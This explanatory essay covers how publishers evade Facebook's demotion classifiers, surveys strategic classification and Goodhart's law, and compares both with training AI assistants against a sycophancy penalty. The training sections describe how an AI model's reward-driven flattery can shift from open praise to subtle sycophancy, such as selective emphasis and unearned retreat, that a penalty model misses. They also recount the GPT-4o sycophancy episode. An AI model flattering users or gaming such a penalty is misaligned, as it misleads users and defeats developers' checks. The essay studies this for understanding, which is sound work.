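# Evading integrity classifiers: publishers who adapt to demotion and assistants trained against a penalty

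## How feeds demote posts and how training penalises responses

Large social platforms choose what to show each user with machine-learning models that estimate how likely the user is to like, share or comment on a post. Some posts attract those reactions with tricks, such as a headline that withholds the one fact a reader wants. Platforms therefore run integrity classifiers, which score posts for such faults, and reduce the reach of posts that score badly. ("Integrity" is the industry's word for work against spam, misinformation and similar abuse.) Developers of AI assistants have a related problem, because they train assistants partly on what users approve of, and users often approve of flattery. A developer may therefore add a model that scores responses for flattery, and reduce the reward for flattering responses.

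In both settings, evasion is a change in behaviour that lowers the classifier's score without removing the fault. It need not be intentional. A publisher (any outside party that posts content on a platform to gain reach, from a news site to a spam page) may copy a rival's successful headline style and so evade a classifier without knowing that one exists.

### Ranking and demotion in a feed

A feed has far more candidate posts than a user will ever see. Facebook (2021) reported an average of more than 1,000 per user per day, for more than two billion people. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes how the company now narrows them down. The system gathers posts from the user's friends, groups and followed Pages, leaving out those flagged for breaking the rules. A lightweight model picks about 500 of them. Other models predict what the user will do with each post,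 and the system converts these predictions into a relevance score and sorts the posts by it. In a longer account of Feed ranking, Meta counts over 100 prediction models, including models for clicks, comments, shares and viewing time. One kind of prediction is that a post is problematic and should get less distribution.

Meta calls it a demotion when a post stays up but fewer people see it. According to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, the size of the reduction can vary with how confident the system is in its prediction and with the poster's past violations. The reduction is based on a demotion classifier, a model that scores posts for a given fault.

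One such fault is clickbait, a headline that withholds or exaggerates information to get a click. Meta's *Clickbait Links* mentions stock phrases ("You'll never guess…"), words in capitals and excessive exclamation marks. Engagement bait is a post that asks for likes, shares, votes, tags or comments to gain reach. When the company began to demote such posts, Silverman and Huang's *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook* gave the example "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" Meta's *Engagement Bait* exempts requests with a specific purpose, such as finding a missing person or raising money. Meta kept both rules when it removed fourteen other demotion guidelines in July 2025, according to the change log in its *Content Distribution Guidelines*.

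A simple formula captures the arrangement:

ranking score = engagement score × demotion factor

Demotion multiplies a post's ranking score by a factor that is 1 if the classifier passes the post and moves towards 0 as the classifier's score rises. This is a simplification. Meta's public description is vaguer, and the evidence for a multiplier comes from internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising the Washington Post's reporting on them, wrote that Facebook could cut a bad post's ranking score in half; *How Facebook Fills the Feed* gives a range of 50 to 90 percent.

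Halving a post's score from 400 points to 200 drops it behind every post with 300. But scores had no ceiling, and a few posts reached a billion points, so they stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee noted. If the factor is one half, bait that more than doubles a post's predicted engagement leaves the publisher better off even when the classifier catches it every time. With a factor of one tenth, the increase must be more than tenfold. A publisher can therefore outweigh a demotion with enough engagement, which is not evasion, or evade it by altering the post until the classifier passes it and the factor returns to 1.

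### What a classifier catches and what it misses

Suppose a random sample of 10,000 posts contains 500 clickbait posts. The prevalence of clickbait, meaning its share of the sample, is 5 percent. Suppose also that the classifier flags 400 of the clickbait posts and 190 of the 9,500 sound ones. Its true positive rate, the share of faulty items that it catches, is 80 percent. Its false positive rate, the share of sound items that it wrongly flags, is 2 percent. Nearly a third of the 590 flagged posts are sound, because sound posts far outnumber clickbait. If engineers lower the score at which a post counts as clickbait, the classifier will catch more clickbait, but a larger number of honest publishers will be punished.

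If publishers reword 200 of the 400 headlines that the classifier used to catch, so that each still withholds the key fact but scores below the threshold, the true positive rate drops to 40 percent and the number of flags falls from 590 to 390. The prevalence of clickbait is still 5 percent, but anyone who tracked only flags would report that it had fallen by a third. The platform will discover the error only if people label a random sample of posts by hand.

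### Reward and penalty in training

An assistant's developer starts with a model trained on large amounts of text, fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, and then uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one step of reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the developer's reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The update changes the policy, which is the technical name for the assistant seen as a rule that gives the probability of each response to each prompt.

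This kind of training is on-policy, meaning that the current model writes the responses the developer scores. Off-policy training uses a fixed set of responses, which people or an earlier model may have written. In on-policy training, every update changes the next batch of responses, so the developer soon has to use the reward signals to score responses that did not exist when the signals were built.

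OpenAI's training combines signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like them. The last of these is the approval reward. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The resulting update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, flattered users so noticeably that the company began to withdraw it three days after release. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had previously limited the flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the new signal. It does show that the signals' relative weights matter and that a developer can upset their balance unintentionally.

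A penalty model makes the check explicit. It scores each response for sycophancy during training and lowers the reward accordingly:

training reward = approval reward − λ × penalty score

Here λ is a weight the developer chooses, and the formula leaves out the other signals. Developers commonly add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's response probabilities away from those of a reference model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes this penalty in the standard objective it sets out.

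Feeds multiply a post's engagement score by a demotion factor, while training subtracts a penalty from a response's score. The difference matters little, because taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and leaves the order of the posts unchanged. In both systems, a fault raises the final score when it adds more than the classifier takes away.

The main difference between feeds and training is who does the optimising. In a feed, thousands of publishers do it, each for its own revenue or influence. A publisher has to guess how the classifier works from changes in its own reach, and writing new headlines takes staff time. In training, the developer's own algorithm does the optimising. It receives a reward for every response, with the penalty already subtracted, and adjusts the policy to increase that reward. The same developer picks the penalty model, sets its weight λ and runs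 the algorithm that optimises against the penalty.

### Open and subtle sycophancy

Sycophancy means pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Praise is its most visible form, but OpenAI wrote that its April update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Suppose a user plans to quit their job and sell houseplants by subscription. Each monthly box will sell for $30 and cost $34 to pack and ship. The user asks the assistant what it thinks of the plan.

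An openly sycophantic assistant calls the plan brilliant and predicts that investors will love it. A more careful one discusses the appeal of houseplants, the steady income from subscriptions and the charm of the brand name, but never mentions the $34. Every sentence in that answer may be true, but its selective emphasis leaves the user with the same false picture as open praise would. An assistant may also point out the loss on each box, then agree that scale changes everything when the user replies that volume will take care of it. The user has supplied no new fact, so the assistant has dropped a correct point only because the user objected. Changing the verdict would have been sensible if the user had produced a quote from a cheaper courier.

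A candid assistant says that the business would lose $4,000 a month with 1,000 subscribers, and that nothing else matters until the price rises or the cost falls. It can say this kindly, but it maintains its assessment when the user protests.

Subtle sycophancy is sycophancy without open praise. It includes selective emphasis, unearned retreat, and mild flattery in an otherwise ordinary answer. Wang and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their survey. They describe surface-level sycophancy as stock phrases of agreement, and the deeper kind as building arguments that suit the user's beliefs and suppressing counterevidence. They say simple penalties can fix the surface form but not the deeper one. They cite no experiment for this, but the houseplant case makes it plausible. A penalty model can detect "brilliant" from the wording, but to penalise the answer that skips the $34, it would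 have to detect the omission, which requires understanding the plan.

Suppose λ is 3 and a candid response gets an approval reward of 6 and a penalty score of 0, for a training reward of 6. Open praise gets an approval reward of 8 but a penalty score of 0.9, which reduces its training reward to 5.3. Selective emphasis gets an approval reward of 7.5 and a penalty score of 0.1, for a training reward of 7.2. A training update on these three responses makes open praise rarer and selective emphasis more common, and the average penalty score can fall as this happens.

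### Goodhart's law and the source of the pressure

A classifier's score is a proxy for something that nobody can measure directly at scale. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later rewording that *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits to Strathern. That paper also describes a well-known case from colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for each rat tail, and the catchers cut off the tails and released the rats so that they would breed.

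The law covers several mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four, and use the word "regulator" for whoever picks the measure and selects by it. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates them with height as a measure of basketball ability:

- Regressional: a measure is the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest values also chooses noise. A random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who stands 6′3″.
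- Extremal: the relationship breaks at values far outside the ordinary range. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: acting on one variable fails to move another that merely went along with it. Someone notices that tall people play well and takes up basketball in order to grow.
- Adversarial: another agent with its own goals bends the measure. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

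Publishers belong under the adversarial heading, in a variety that Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, after a supposed bounty on cobras in British India that led people to breed them. The regulator's incentive changes what the agent wants, and the agent then finds a way to move the measure by changing something that was constant or unobserved when the regulator first studied it. In a headline, that can be the wording. "You won't believe" and a withheld fact used to appear together because nobody had a reason to separate them, but demotion gives publishers a reason to drop the phrase and still withhold the fact.

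Regressional and extremal failures can occur without a second party. A penalty model will mistakenly rate some sycophantic responses as clean, and an update that favours high reward will reinforce those responses. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. According to Wang and colleagues, stronger optimisation also pushes the policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where its scores are least reliable.

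El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the harm from optimising a measure depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal, meaning the size of the rare, large errors. Further optimisation stops helping in the weak case but does damage in the strong case, which is more likely when the tail is long. Determining which case applies to a given penalty model would require measuring its errors, because the theorem does not settle this.

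*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the "adversarial" category in the four-way scheme is very broad and, more tentatively, that it depends on the presence of agents while the neighbouring types have statistical definitions. The objection has some force, since Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that an agent does its damage through the other mechanisms. A publisher's reworded headline and an assistant's selective emphasis may get past a classifier through the same weakness. A trained model with aims of its own would count as an adversary, a prospect Garrabrant discusses, but flattery under a penalty does not require such aims.

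The remedies in Garrabrant's post differ by type of failure. Against human adversaries, he suggests keeping the measure secret, and Meta does deliberately say less about the signals it uses to find problematic content, to guard against abuse. Against extremal failure, he recommends choosing options that score high but aren't so extreme that the measure no longer applies. A KL penalty imposes this kind of restraint. Secrecy is of little use to a developer whose own training algorithm receives the score. A publisher has its own goals and a training process has none, but if only the classifier's weakness matters, a decade of platform experience should carry over to AI training almost unchanged. Some of that experience will mislead if the evader's resources, knowledge and motives matter too.

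## How publishers adapted to Facebook's demotions

Since 2014 Facebook has repeated the same cycle several times. Its staff label examples of a fault in posts, its engineers train a classifier on the labels, and the feed shows posts that score badly to fewer people. Publishers see their traffic fall and change what they post. Some drop the fault, while others find a form of it that the classifier misses, and Facebook then extends the classifier. Facebook described its changes in dated announcements. There is much less evidence of how publishers responded, and most of it is traffic data, which can't show whether a publisher dropped the fault or only reworded its posts.

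### Quick returns from a link

In the first round, in August 2014, Facebook began to infer clickbait from what readers did after they clicked, without using labelled headlines. El-Arini and Tang (2014), in *News Feed FYI*, explained that headlines that revealed little about the article drew many clicks, which caused the feed to show the post to more people. Yet in a company survey, people preferred headlines that helped them decide, before clicking, whether to read the article 80 percent of the time.

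Facebook added two signals. One was how long a reader stayed away from Facebook after following a link, since a reader who came straight back had probably not found what the headline promised. The other compared the number of clicks with the number of likes, comments and shares, on the reasoning that people who valued an article would react to it when they returned. Neither signal depended on wording, so rephrasing a headline did not help a publisher unless it also changed what readers did.

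Publishers could keep visitors on their sites longer without improving the article, for example with a slideshow that reveals the answer on the twelfth slide. Nieman Lab (2014) suggested that low-quality viral sites might evade the change if they could get visitors to stay for a few minutes, and quoted the journalist John Herrman, who thought that time on site favoured much of what people in the media call clickbait. Facebook also compared clicks with likes, and a publisher could improve that ratio by asking for likes. Likes already helped a post's ranking, so the 2014 change at most added to an existing incentive to ask for them.

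Facebook gave no figures on how many publishers took either route. Two years later, Peysakhovich and Hendrix wrote in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* that the earlier change had helped but that Pages still relied on clickbait headlines. In *You’ll Never Guess What Facebook Is Doing to Reduce Clickbait*, Ingram (2016) described the new measure as the fourth or fifth in two years with the same aim, and thought it inevitable that media companies so dependent on Facebook would try to game its algorithm. Persistent clickbait does not prove that publishers evaded the demotion, because the extra clicks may have outweighed it.

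### Phrases that give a headline away

The system that Peysakhovich and Hendrix announced in August 2016 identified clickbait by the wording of headlines. Facebook's staff first categorised tens of thousands of headlines by two criteria: whether the headline withholds information that a reader needs to understand what the article is about, and whether it exaggerates in a way that creates misleading expectations. "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet…" withholds information. "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!" exaggerates, because according to the article apples are bad only for someone who eats too many every day. A team reviewed thousands of headlines and checked one another's work. The system then looked for phrases that were common in clickbait headlines but not in others. Peysakhovich and Hendrix compared this to how many email spam filters work.

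Facebook did not publish a formula, but a simple spam filter illustrates the general method. Suppose 5 percent of headlines are clickbait, which gives starting odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that "you'll never believe" appears in 300 of every 10,000 clickbait headlines and in 3 of every 10,000 others. The phrase is 100 times as common in clickbait, so when a headline contains it, the filter multiplies the odds by 100, to 100 to 19, or a probability of 84 percent.

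If an editor changes the headline to "Star Trips and Falls on Red Carpet", the reader still does not learn who fell. But if the new words are as common in ordinary headlines as in clickbait, the odds that the headline is clickbait stay at 1 to 19, a probability of 5 percent. The filter lists phrases that usually go with a withheld fact, but it does not represent the fact itself. Facebook could label headlines of the new kind and retrain the filter, and Peysakhovich and Hendrix promised further updates. Retraining helps as long as the new headlines share some phrase that ordinary ones lack.

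Under the 2016 measure, a publisher could also keep its reach while slipping an occasional clickbait headline into ordinary coverage. The measure demoted links only from Pages and web domains that consistently posted clickbait, and it lifted the demotion once a Page gave up the habit. When Facebook changed the rule in May 2017, an advertising executive told Digiday, in *What to know about Facebook's war on clickbait*, that blocking whole Pages would catch publishers that posted mostly clickbait but might miss a reputable one with a single bad headline.

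### Single posts and separate signals

In 2017, Facebook began to score individual posts as well as Pages and domains, as Babu, Liu and Zhang announced in *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines*. It also replaced its joint test for clickbait with separate signals for withholding information and for exaggeration. Staff had by then judged hundreds of thousands of headlines on each fault separately. For example, "When She Looked Under Her Couch Cushions And Saw THIS…" withholds information, while a headline that promises everlasting youth from ginger tea exaggerates.

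Babu and colleagues wrote that using separate signals for exaggerating and withholding detected clickbait better. They gave no error rates and did not explain the improvement, but one likely reason is that pooling the two kinds of headline dilutes the cues specific to each. Suppose that "WOW!" appears in 5 percent of exaggerated headlines, in 0.05 percent of ordinary ones, and never in headlines that only withhold. The word is then 100 times as common in exaggerated headlines as in ordinary ones. If exaggerated headlines make up a fifth of a pooled clickbait set, "WOW!" appears in 1 percent of the pool, which is only 20 times the ordinary rate. A publisher that specialises in one fault is harder to catch with a classifier that treats both as a single category.

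At the end of June, Facebook limited the reach of people known to post clickbait stories frequently, according to a Reuters report in Fortune, *Facebook Is Changing Its News Feed Algorithm Again* (2017). In less than a year, the company had gone from demoting Pages and domains to demoting single posts and then individual sharers. Nate Elliott, a marketing adviser, told Digiday that Facebook would be fighting clickbait every day for the rest of its existence.

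### The engagement-bait model and its extensions

Clickbait classifiers did not address posts in which publishers begged for reactions, so Facebook built another model in December 2017 to detect several types of this engagement bait. Its teams trained the model on hundreds of thousands of posts they had reviewed and categorised. Silverman and Huang announced that Facebook would start demoting individual posts that week. It would phase in a stricter demotion of Pages that repeatedly used bait over several weeks, to give publishers time to stop using it.

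At first the model covered only posts in English. Facebook had extended it to Spanish, Arabic, French, Italian, German and Portuguese by 4 April 2018, and it covered 23 languages by 25 June. On 13 November Facebook began to demote comments that contained engagement bait, and on 30 January 2019 it began to demote videos with engagement bait in the audio. Facebook extended the clickbait demotion separately, to Russian, Turkish, Hindi and several other languages in July 2018, and to Indonesian and Bengali in December.

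These dates show when Facebook extended its classifier to places it had not reached, including comments and soundtracks. The announcements don't establish that publishers had moved their bait there to avoid demotion. For example, a phrase list drawn from English headlines is useless for Hungarian ones, and Hungarian Pages had presumably posted bait all along.

Engagement bait is more likely to have moved to comments and audio than to other languages, since a publisher could easily put "share this with a friend" in the first comment instead of the post, or have a presenter say it aloud. To show that publishers did so, Facebook would need to count the bait in comments and audio before and after December 2017, preferably for the same Pages, and its announcements contain no such counts. Hindi would make a good test case because Facebook announced the demotion of engagement bait in Hindi on 26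 April 2018 and of clickbait on 11 July. For about eleven weeks, a Hindi-language Page could apparently replace engagement bait with clickbait without a penalty.

### What happened to referrals

The best outside evidence on how publishers fared comes from *Algorithms and Online News* (Chiou and Tucker, 2025). The paper studies referrals, which are visits that reach a news site from a platform. It uses monthly data from comScore, a company that monitors the online behaviour of a panel of over two million people in the United States. The sample covers the sites of 136 news outlets founded between 1786 and 2016, including CNN, Fox News and the New York Times.

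Chiou and Tucker give the period as August 2017 to March 2018. The main regressions appear to cover only October to March, since they use 1,632 observations (136 sites × 2 platforms × 6 months).

Facebook began to demote engagement bait on 18 December 2017. A simple comparison of referrals before and after that date would mix the effect of the demotion with the season, because referrals rose towards the end of the year and fell at the start of the next. Chiou and Tucker therefore used Twitter as a control, on the grounds that it did not change its algorithm in those months. Their method, difference-in-differences, comes down to a ratio of two ratios:

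effect = (Facebook referrals after ÷ before) ÷ (Twitter referrals after ÷ before)

Suppose a site's monthly referrals from Twitter fall from 1,000 to 900, and those from Facebook fall from 10,000 to 7,740. Twitter referrals are then at 0.9 of their earlier level and Facebook referrals at 0.774. Dividing 0.774 by 0.9 gives 0.86, so Facebook referrals have dropped by 14 percent beyond whatever affected both platforms.

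Chiou and Tucker's estimate was also 0.86, a fall of about 14 percent. In their regression of the logarithm of referrals, the coefficient for Facebook after the demotion was −0.149, and e^−0.149 is 0.86. They also give the fall as 24 percent in one passage, because a footnote miscalculates 1 − 0.86 as 0.24.

The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.0835, and is significant only at the 10 percent level. A 95 percent confidence interval calculated from these numbers runs from a fall of about 27 percent to a rise of about 1 percent.

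It is also unclear whether the decline began with the demotion. Chiou and Tucker compared October with November, before Facebook had changed anything, and found no statistically significant divergence between the platforms, which they call reassuring. But the coefficient was −0.217, a bigger drop than the one they attribute to the demotion, with a standard error of 0.142. The test therefore cannot rule out that Facebook referrals were already falling. Chiou and Tucker report, however, that their results hold when they leave October out.

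The differences between sites are more informative than the average. Chiou and Tucker divided the sites into four groups by founding year and found that Facebook referrals to the newest group dropped by about 39 percent relative to the oldest, a result significant at the 5 percent level. They could not distinguish the two middle groups from the oldest. Their explanation is that new sites have fewer loyal readers and so more reason to use bait. This is plausible, but they had no data on the posts, so they could not check whether the sites that lost traffic had used bait.

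To study adaptation, they used each site's score for search-engine optimisation, which means designing a website so that search engines send it visitors, as a measure of its staff's general internet skills. They ran separate month-by-month estimates for sites above and below the median score. Among the high scorers, Facebook referrals fell relative to Twitter in December and returned to their earlier levels in January. Referrals to the low scorers did not recover in this way.

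The speed is striking because Facebook had only just begun the demotion and planned to bring in the stricter penalty for Pages over the following weeks. If the dip was real, the skilled sites recovered while the pressure on repeat users of bait was probably increasing. Chiou and Tucker report only "some evidence" of recovery. Each half of the sample has about 68 sites, and December included just two weeks of the demotion, so the dip and rebound could partly be noise.

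Chiou and Tucker offer two explanations for the recovery and cannot choose between them. The sites may have replaced engagement bait with other, equally effective ways of attracting readers, as Facebook intended, or they may have evaded the demotion by finding ways to "game" the new algorithm. A site that swapped "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" for a good horoscope and a site that swapped it for "Any Aries here?" could have identical referral figures. To tell them apart, people would have to read a random sample of each site's posts from November and January, ideally without knowing which month each post came from.

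At the end of January 2018, Facebook began giving priority to posts from friends and family, which alarmed publishers far more than the December demotion had. Chiou and Tucker found that this change had no measurable effect on referrals to news sites. They also found that the number of users logging off from Facebook fell by about 20 percent relative to Twitter after the December demotion, and they take this as a sign that users liked the cleaner feed. That figure is based on twelve observations, one per platform per month, so anything else that happened on either platform that December could explain it.

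### Misspelt tags on Instagram

Researchers need the text of posts to measure how their wording changes. Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech had this text for a group of Instagram users who posted in support of eating disorders. Instagram had banned some of the group's tags from search, and people began misspelling them. The 2016 study, *#thyghgapp*, is named after a misspelling of "thigh gap".

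Georgia Tech reported in *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) that posts under the altered tags discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the larger community of people with eating disorders. The ban had not removed the content, which continued under new spellings. Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing links to help organisations to anyone who selected them.

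*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up study of more than two million posts, found that spelling variation became more frequent over time. The three spellings in the title show how a tag can drift. A person can easily recognise each one, but a system that looks for exact matches treats them as different strings. When the platform adds a misspelling to its list, users only need to change another letter.

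Some of this variation served purposes other than evasion. Stewart and colleagues point out that distinctive spelling also builds solidarity within a community and sets it apart from outsiders, so some of the new tags might have spread without any ban. Unlike clickbait publishers, these users wanted to find one another and had no advertising revenue at stake. They also faced a list of banned words, which is much easier to get around than a trained classifier.

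The study was possible because every misspelt tag has a correct spelling to compare it with. A rewritten headline such as "Star Trips and Falls on Red Carpet" has no such original, so counting these headlines would mean judging, article by article, whether each one withheld something the reader needed. That difficulty, as much as any restraint by publishers, may explain why there is no comparable measurement for clickbait.

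### Spam and copied posts, 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Facebook's owner, Meta, was dealing with different tricks. Its *Cracking Down on Spammy Content on Facebook* (2025) describes posts with long, distracting captions and too many hashtags, and others with captions unrelated to the content, such as a picture of a cute dog captioned with facts about airplanes. Accounts that did this would reach only their own followers and could no longer earn money from their posts. Meta conceded that the intentions behind such posts were not always malicious.

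At the same time, Facebook announced measures against organised spam. Networks of hundreds of accounts that shared the same content would lose their earnings and might lose reach, and Facebook would show comments less widely when it detected coordinated fake engagement. Nolan (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg wants to bring back the ‘OG’ Facebook experience*, suggested that the company might also be targeting "AI slop", low-effort material mass-produced with AI, though Meta's announcement did not mention AI.

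Meta has removed demotion guidelines as well as added them. According to its change log, the company added a guideline in December 2021 to demote Pages whose videos were mainly other people's work, then removed it in October 2023 because it no longer reduced those Pages' reach. In July 2025 it withdrew the guideline described in Meta's *Inauthentic sharing*, which covered coordinated posting of the same content by many seemingly unrelated accounts. About three months earlier, Meta had announced action against spam networks that did much the same thing. Meta gave no reason for the withdrawal in the log, and it may remove a guideline because it has reorganised its rules. An outsider would therefore learn little from the number of guidelines about how hard Meta was trying to reduce a given problem.

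By March 2026, Meta was again targeting copied videos. Its *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (2026) says that merely adding a border or captions to someone else's video, or changing its speed, does not make it original. Stitching clips together, reacting to them with facial expressions or narrating what is already on screen is not enough either. A video counts as original if the creator appears in it and adds new information or analysis. Accounts that mostly post copied material may lose recommendations and earnings, and creators can appeal.

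These minor edits resemble the rewording of a headline. Adding a border or changing the speed alters the file but leaves the viewer with the same video, so a system that compares files too literally would miss the copy. Meta does not say that creators made these edits to evade detection. Someone may add captions because many people watch with the sound off, but the edit has the same effect on a crude matching system.

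Meta said that views of original Reels (its short videos) and the time people spent watching them both roughly doubled in the second half of 2025 compared with the same period of 2024. It said reports of accounts impersonating large creators fell by 33 percent during 2025. But Meta gave no figure for copied Reels, so the increase in views could reflect people watching more Reels of every kind. Meta also did not explain how it decided which Reels were original. If it used a classifier, any copies the classifier missed would have been counted as original.

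Prevalence would be a better measure, and Meta publishes it for some other problems. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15 to 0.16 percent, but the summary has no figure for clickbait, engagement bait or copied posts. The summary also reports that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted. Because that figure is a share of all content, it doesn't show what share of removals were mistaken, and it doesn't cover demotions.

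Some publishers say that the originality rules have hit them by mistake. In August 2026 the Polish technology site Spider's Web complained in *Facebook zablokował nasz fanpage, oszukańcze reklamy zostają. Co za kpina* (2026) that Facebook had stopped recommending its entertainment section's page for posting too much unoriginal material, a few weeks after doing the same to its main page. According to the site, its own editors wrote all the articles, and the page did little except promote them with photos, text or quotations, following good practice for the algorithms. It accused Meta of suppressing publishers so that they would buy advertising, but offered no direct evidence of that motive. This is only the publisher's account, but if it is accurate, the classifier penalised original work while other pages were getting copied material through with simple format changes, or at least making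 such changes often enough for Meta to list them.

Meta's newest rule requires creators to label realistic images, video and audio made with AI. Meta announced the rule on 2 December 2026 and said it would limit the reach of unlabelled items, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026). Accounts that repeatedly omit the label will lose recommendations to new audiences. Meta admits that it cannot yet detect all AI content, according to VietNamNet's *Facebook hạn chế đề xuất nội dung AI không gắn nhãn*.

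When Meta detects an unlabelled item, it notifies the creator, who can then add the label or ask for a review. This is fair to someone whose genuine photograph the detector flagged, but creators can also learn more precisely from these notices what the detector catches than publishers could from falling traffic in 2014. A creator who posts ten unlabelled videos and receives notices about four has six examples of what Meta's system misses.

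## Publishers as strategic agents: costs, competition and equilibrium

Facebook's traffic data cannot explain why one publisher fixes a fault while another disguises it. Game theory offers a way to reason about the choice by treating the publisher as a strategic agent, who knows how the platform will judge a post and chooses the version that benefits them most. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) formalized this idea in *Strategic Classification*, and much later work builds on their model. Their first example is school admissions. The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, so an admissions classifier could use it, but parents who learn this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

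### When evasion pays

In the model, the platform moves first and announces a classifier f, which gives a post +1 if it passes and −1 if it fails. The publisher then sees f and may change its post x into another post y, at a cost c(x, y). Its best response is

Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y)

A fail is worth −1 to a publisher and a pass is worth +1, so turning a fail into a pass gains 2. A publisher with a failing post therefore makes the lowest-cost change that would get it to pass, provided that change costs less than 2. The platform aims to classify each altered post as the original deserved.

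The same reasoning applies to a single headline. Suppose a clickbait headline earns 10 units of traffic, or 5 if the platform catches and demotes it. A candid headline for the same article earns 7. The publisher can also reword the bait so that it passes, which lowers the payoff by c units to 10 − c. Demoted bait earns less than the candid headline, so the publisher compares 10 − c with 7 and evades when c is below 3.

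If the platform now makes the demotion harsher, so that caught bait earns 1 instead of 5, the publisher's decision stays the same. It had already ruled out demoted bait, and its alternative to evasion is still the candid headline at 7. Severity matters only while demoted bait earns more than the candid headline. Under a mild demotion that left the bait with 8 units, the publisher would evade if c were below 2 and otherwise accept the demotion. In general, it evades when

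c < B − max(D, H)

where B is the traffic of undetected bait, D that of demoted bait and H that of the candid headline. Once D is below H, the platform has to work on the other terms. It could give candid headlines more reach, which raises H, or use a classifier that compares the headline with the article, which should raise c.

This assumes that the reworded bait always passes. If it passes only 80 percent of the time and the platform demotes it otherwise, it earns 9 units on average when demoted bait earns 5, and the publisher evades if c is below 2. If demoted bait earns only 1 unit, the average falls to 8.2 and the publisher evades only if c is below 1.2. A harsh penalty can therefore deter a publisher that is unsure what the classifier catches, even though it has no effect on one that knows.

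Staff time is only part of c. Hardt and colleagues, writing about spam, note that a spammer can easily delete a malware link, but the message then no longer serves its purpose. Similarly, a publisher that replaces "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped" with "Star Trips and Falls on Red Carpet" probably loses clicks, and c includes that loss. Skill lowers c, which would fit Chiou and Tucker's finding that referrals recovered at sites with high search-optimisation scores. In AI training, the nearest counterpart to c is the KL penalty.

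### Classifiers that allow for gaming

A platform that knows what it costs publishers to change their posts can account for those costs in advance. Hardt and colleagues proved this for separable costs. In the simplest case, each version of a post has a fixed cost, and a publisher that switches versions incurs the difference if the new version costs more and nothing if it costs less.

Suppose that headlines have a score for informativeness and that each extra point costs the publisher 1. The platform wants to pass headlines that originally scored above 6. Since a pass is worth 2, publishers will add anything less than two points to get one, so the platform sets the threshold at 8. Publishers whose headlines started above 6 raise them to 8 if necessary, and the rest don't, because doing so would cost at least as much as a pass is worth. The platform then classifies every headline correctly,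 but publishers of sound headlines that started between 6 and 8 must bear the cost of raising their scores because the threshold was set high enough to exclude others.

*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that under separable costs, for any two posts, changing one into the other is free in at least one direction. This is unrealistic if c means an editor's time. It is easier to accept if c means lost revenue, because a spammer loses nothing by switching to a more profitable message. Hardt and colleagues proved that without some restriction on costs, no efficient method can get reliably close to the best classifier unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

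They also tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assigned rough costs to changing 15 features, with a high cost for gaining followers, for instance, and a low one for adding words. They then used these costs to simulate how spammers would respond. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong. Because the gaming was simulated, the result applies to spammers who behave as the model assumes.

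### Why quality and clickbait can rise together

Strategic classification looks at each publisher separately, but publishers also compete with one another for places in the feed. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this competition. Each publisher produces one post and chooses its quality q and its amount of gaming g, meaning tricks such as sensational wording. In their simplest example,

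engagement = q + g

cost = q + γg, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1

user's benefit = q − g/t + α

Quality and gaming raise engagement equally, but gaming takes less effort because γ is below 1. Users dislike gaming, though less if their tolerance t is high. The benefit to a user of a post that took no effort is α. The platform shows the post with the highest engagement among those that leave the user no worse off than going elsewhere, since the user would refuse the rest. Being shown is worth 1 to the publisher.

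Suppose t and α are both 1 and γ is 0.1. Gaming is the cheapest way to gain engagement, so a publisher starts there. With no quality, it can raise g to 1, where the user's benefit reaches zero. Any more gaming would drive the user away unless the publisher added an equal amount of quality. A post with g = 1 and q = 0 costs 0.1 and has an engagement of 1. To reach an engagement of 2, the publisher needs g = 1.5 and q = 0.5, which costs 0.65. Publishers that compete harder therefore use more gaming and more quality.

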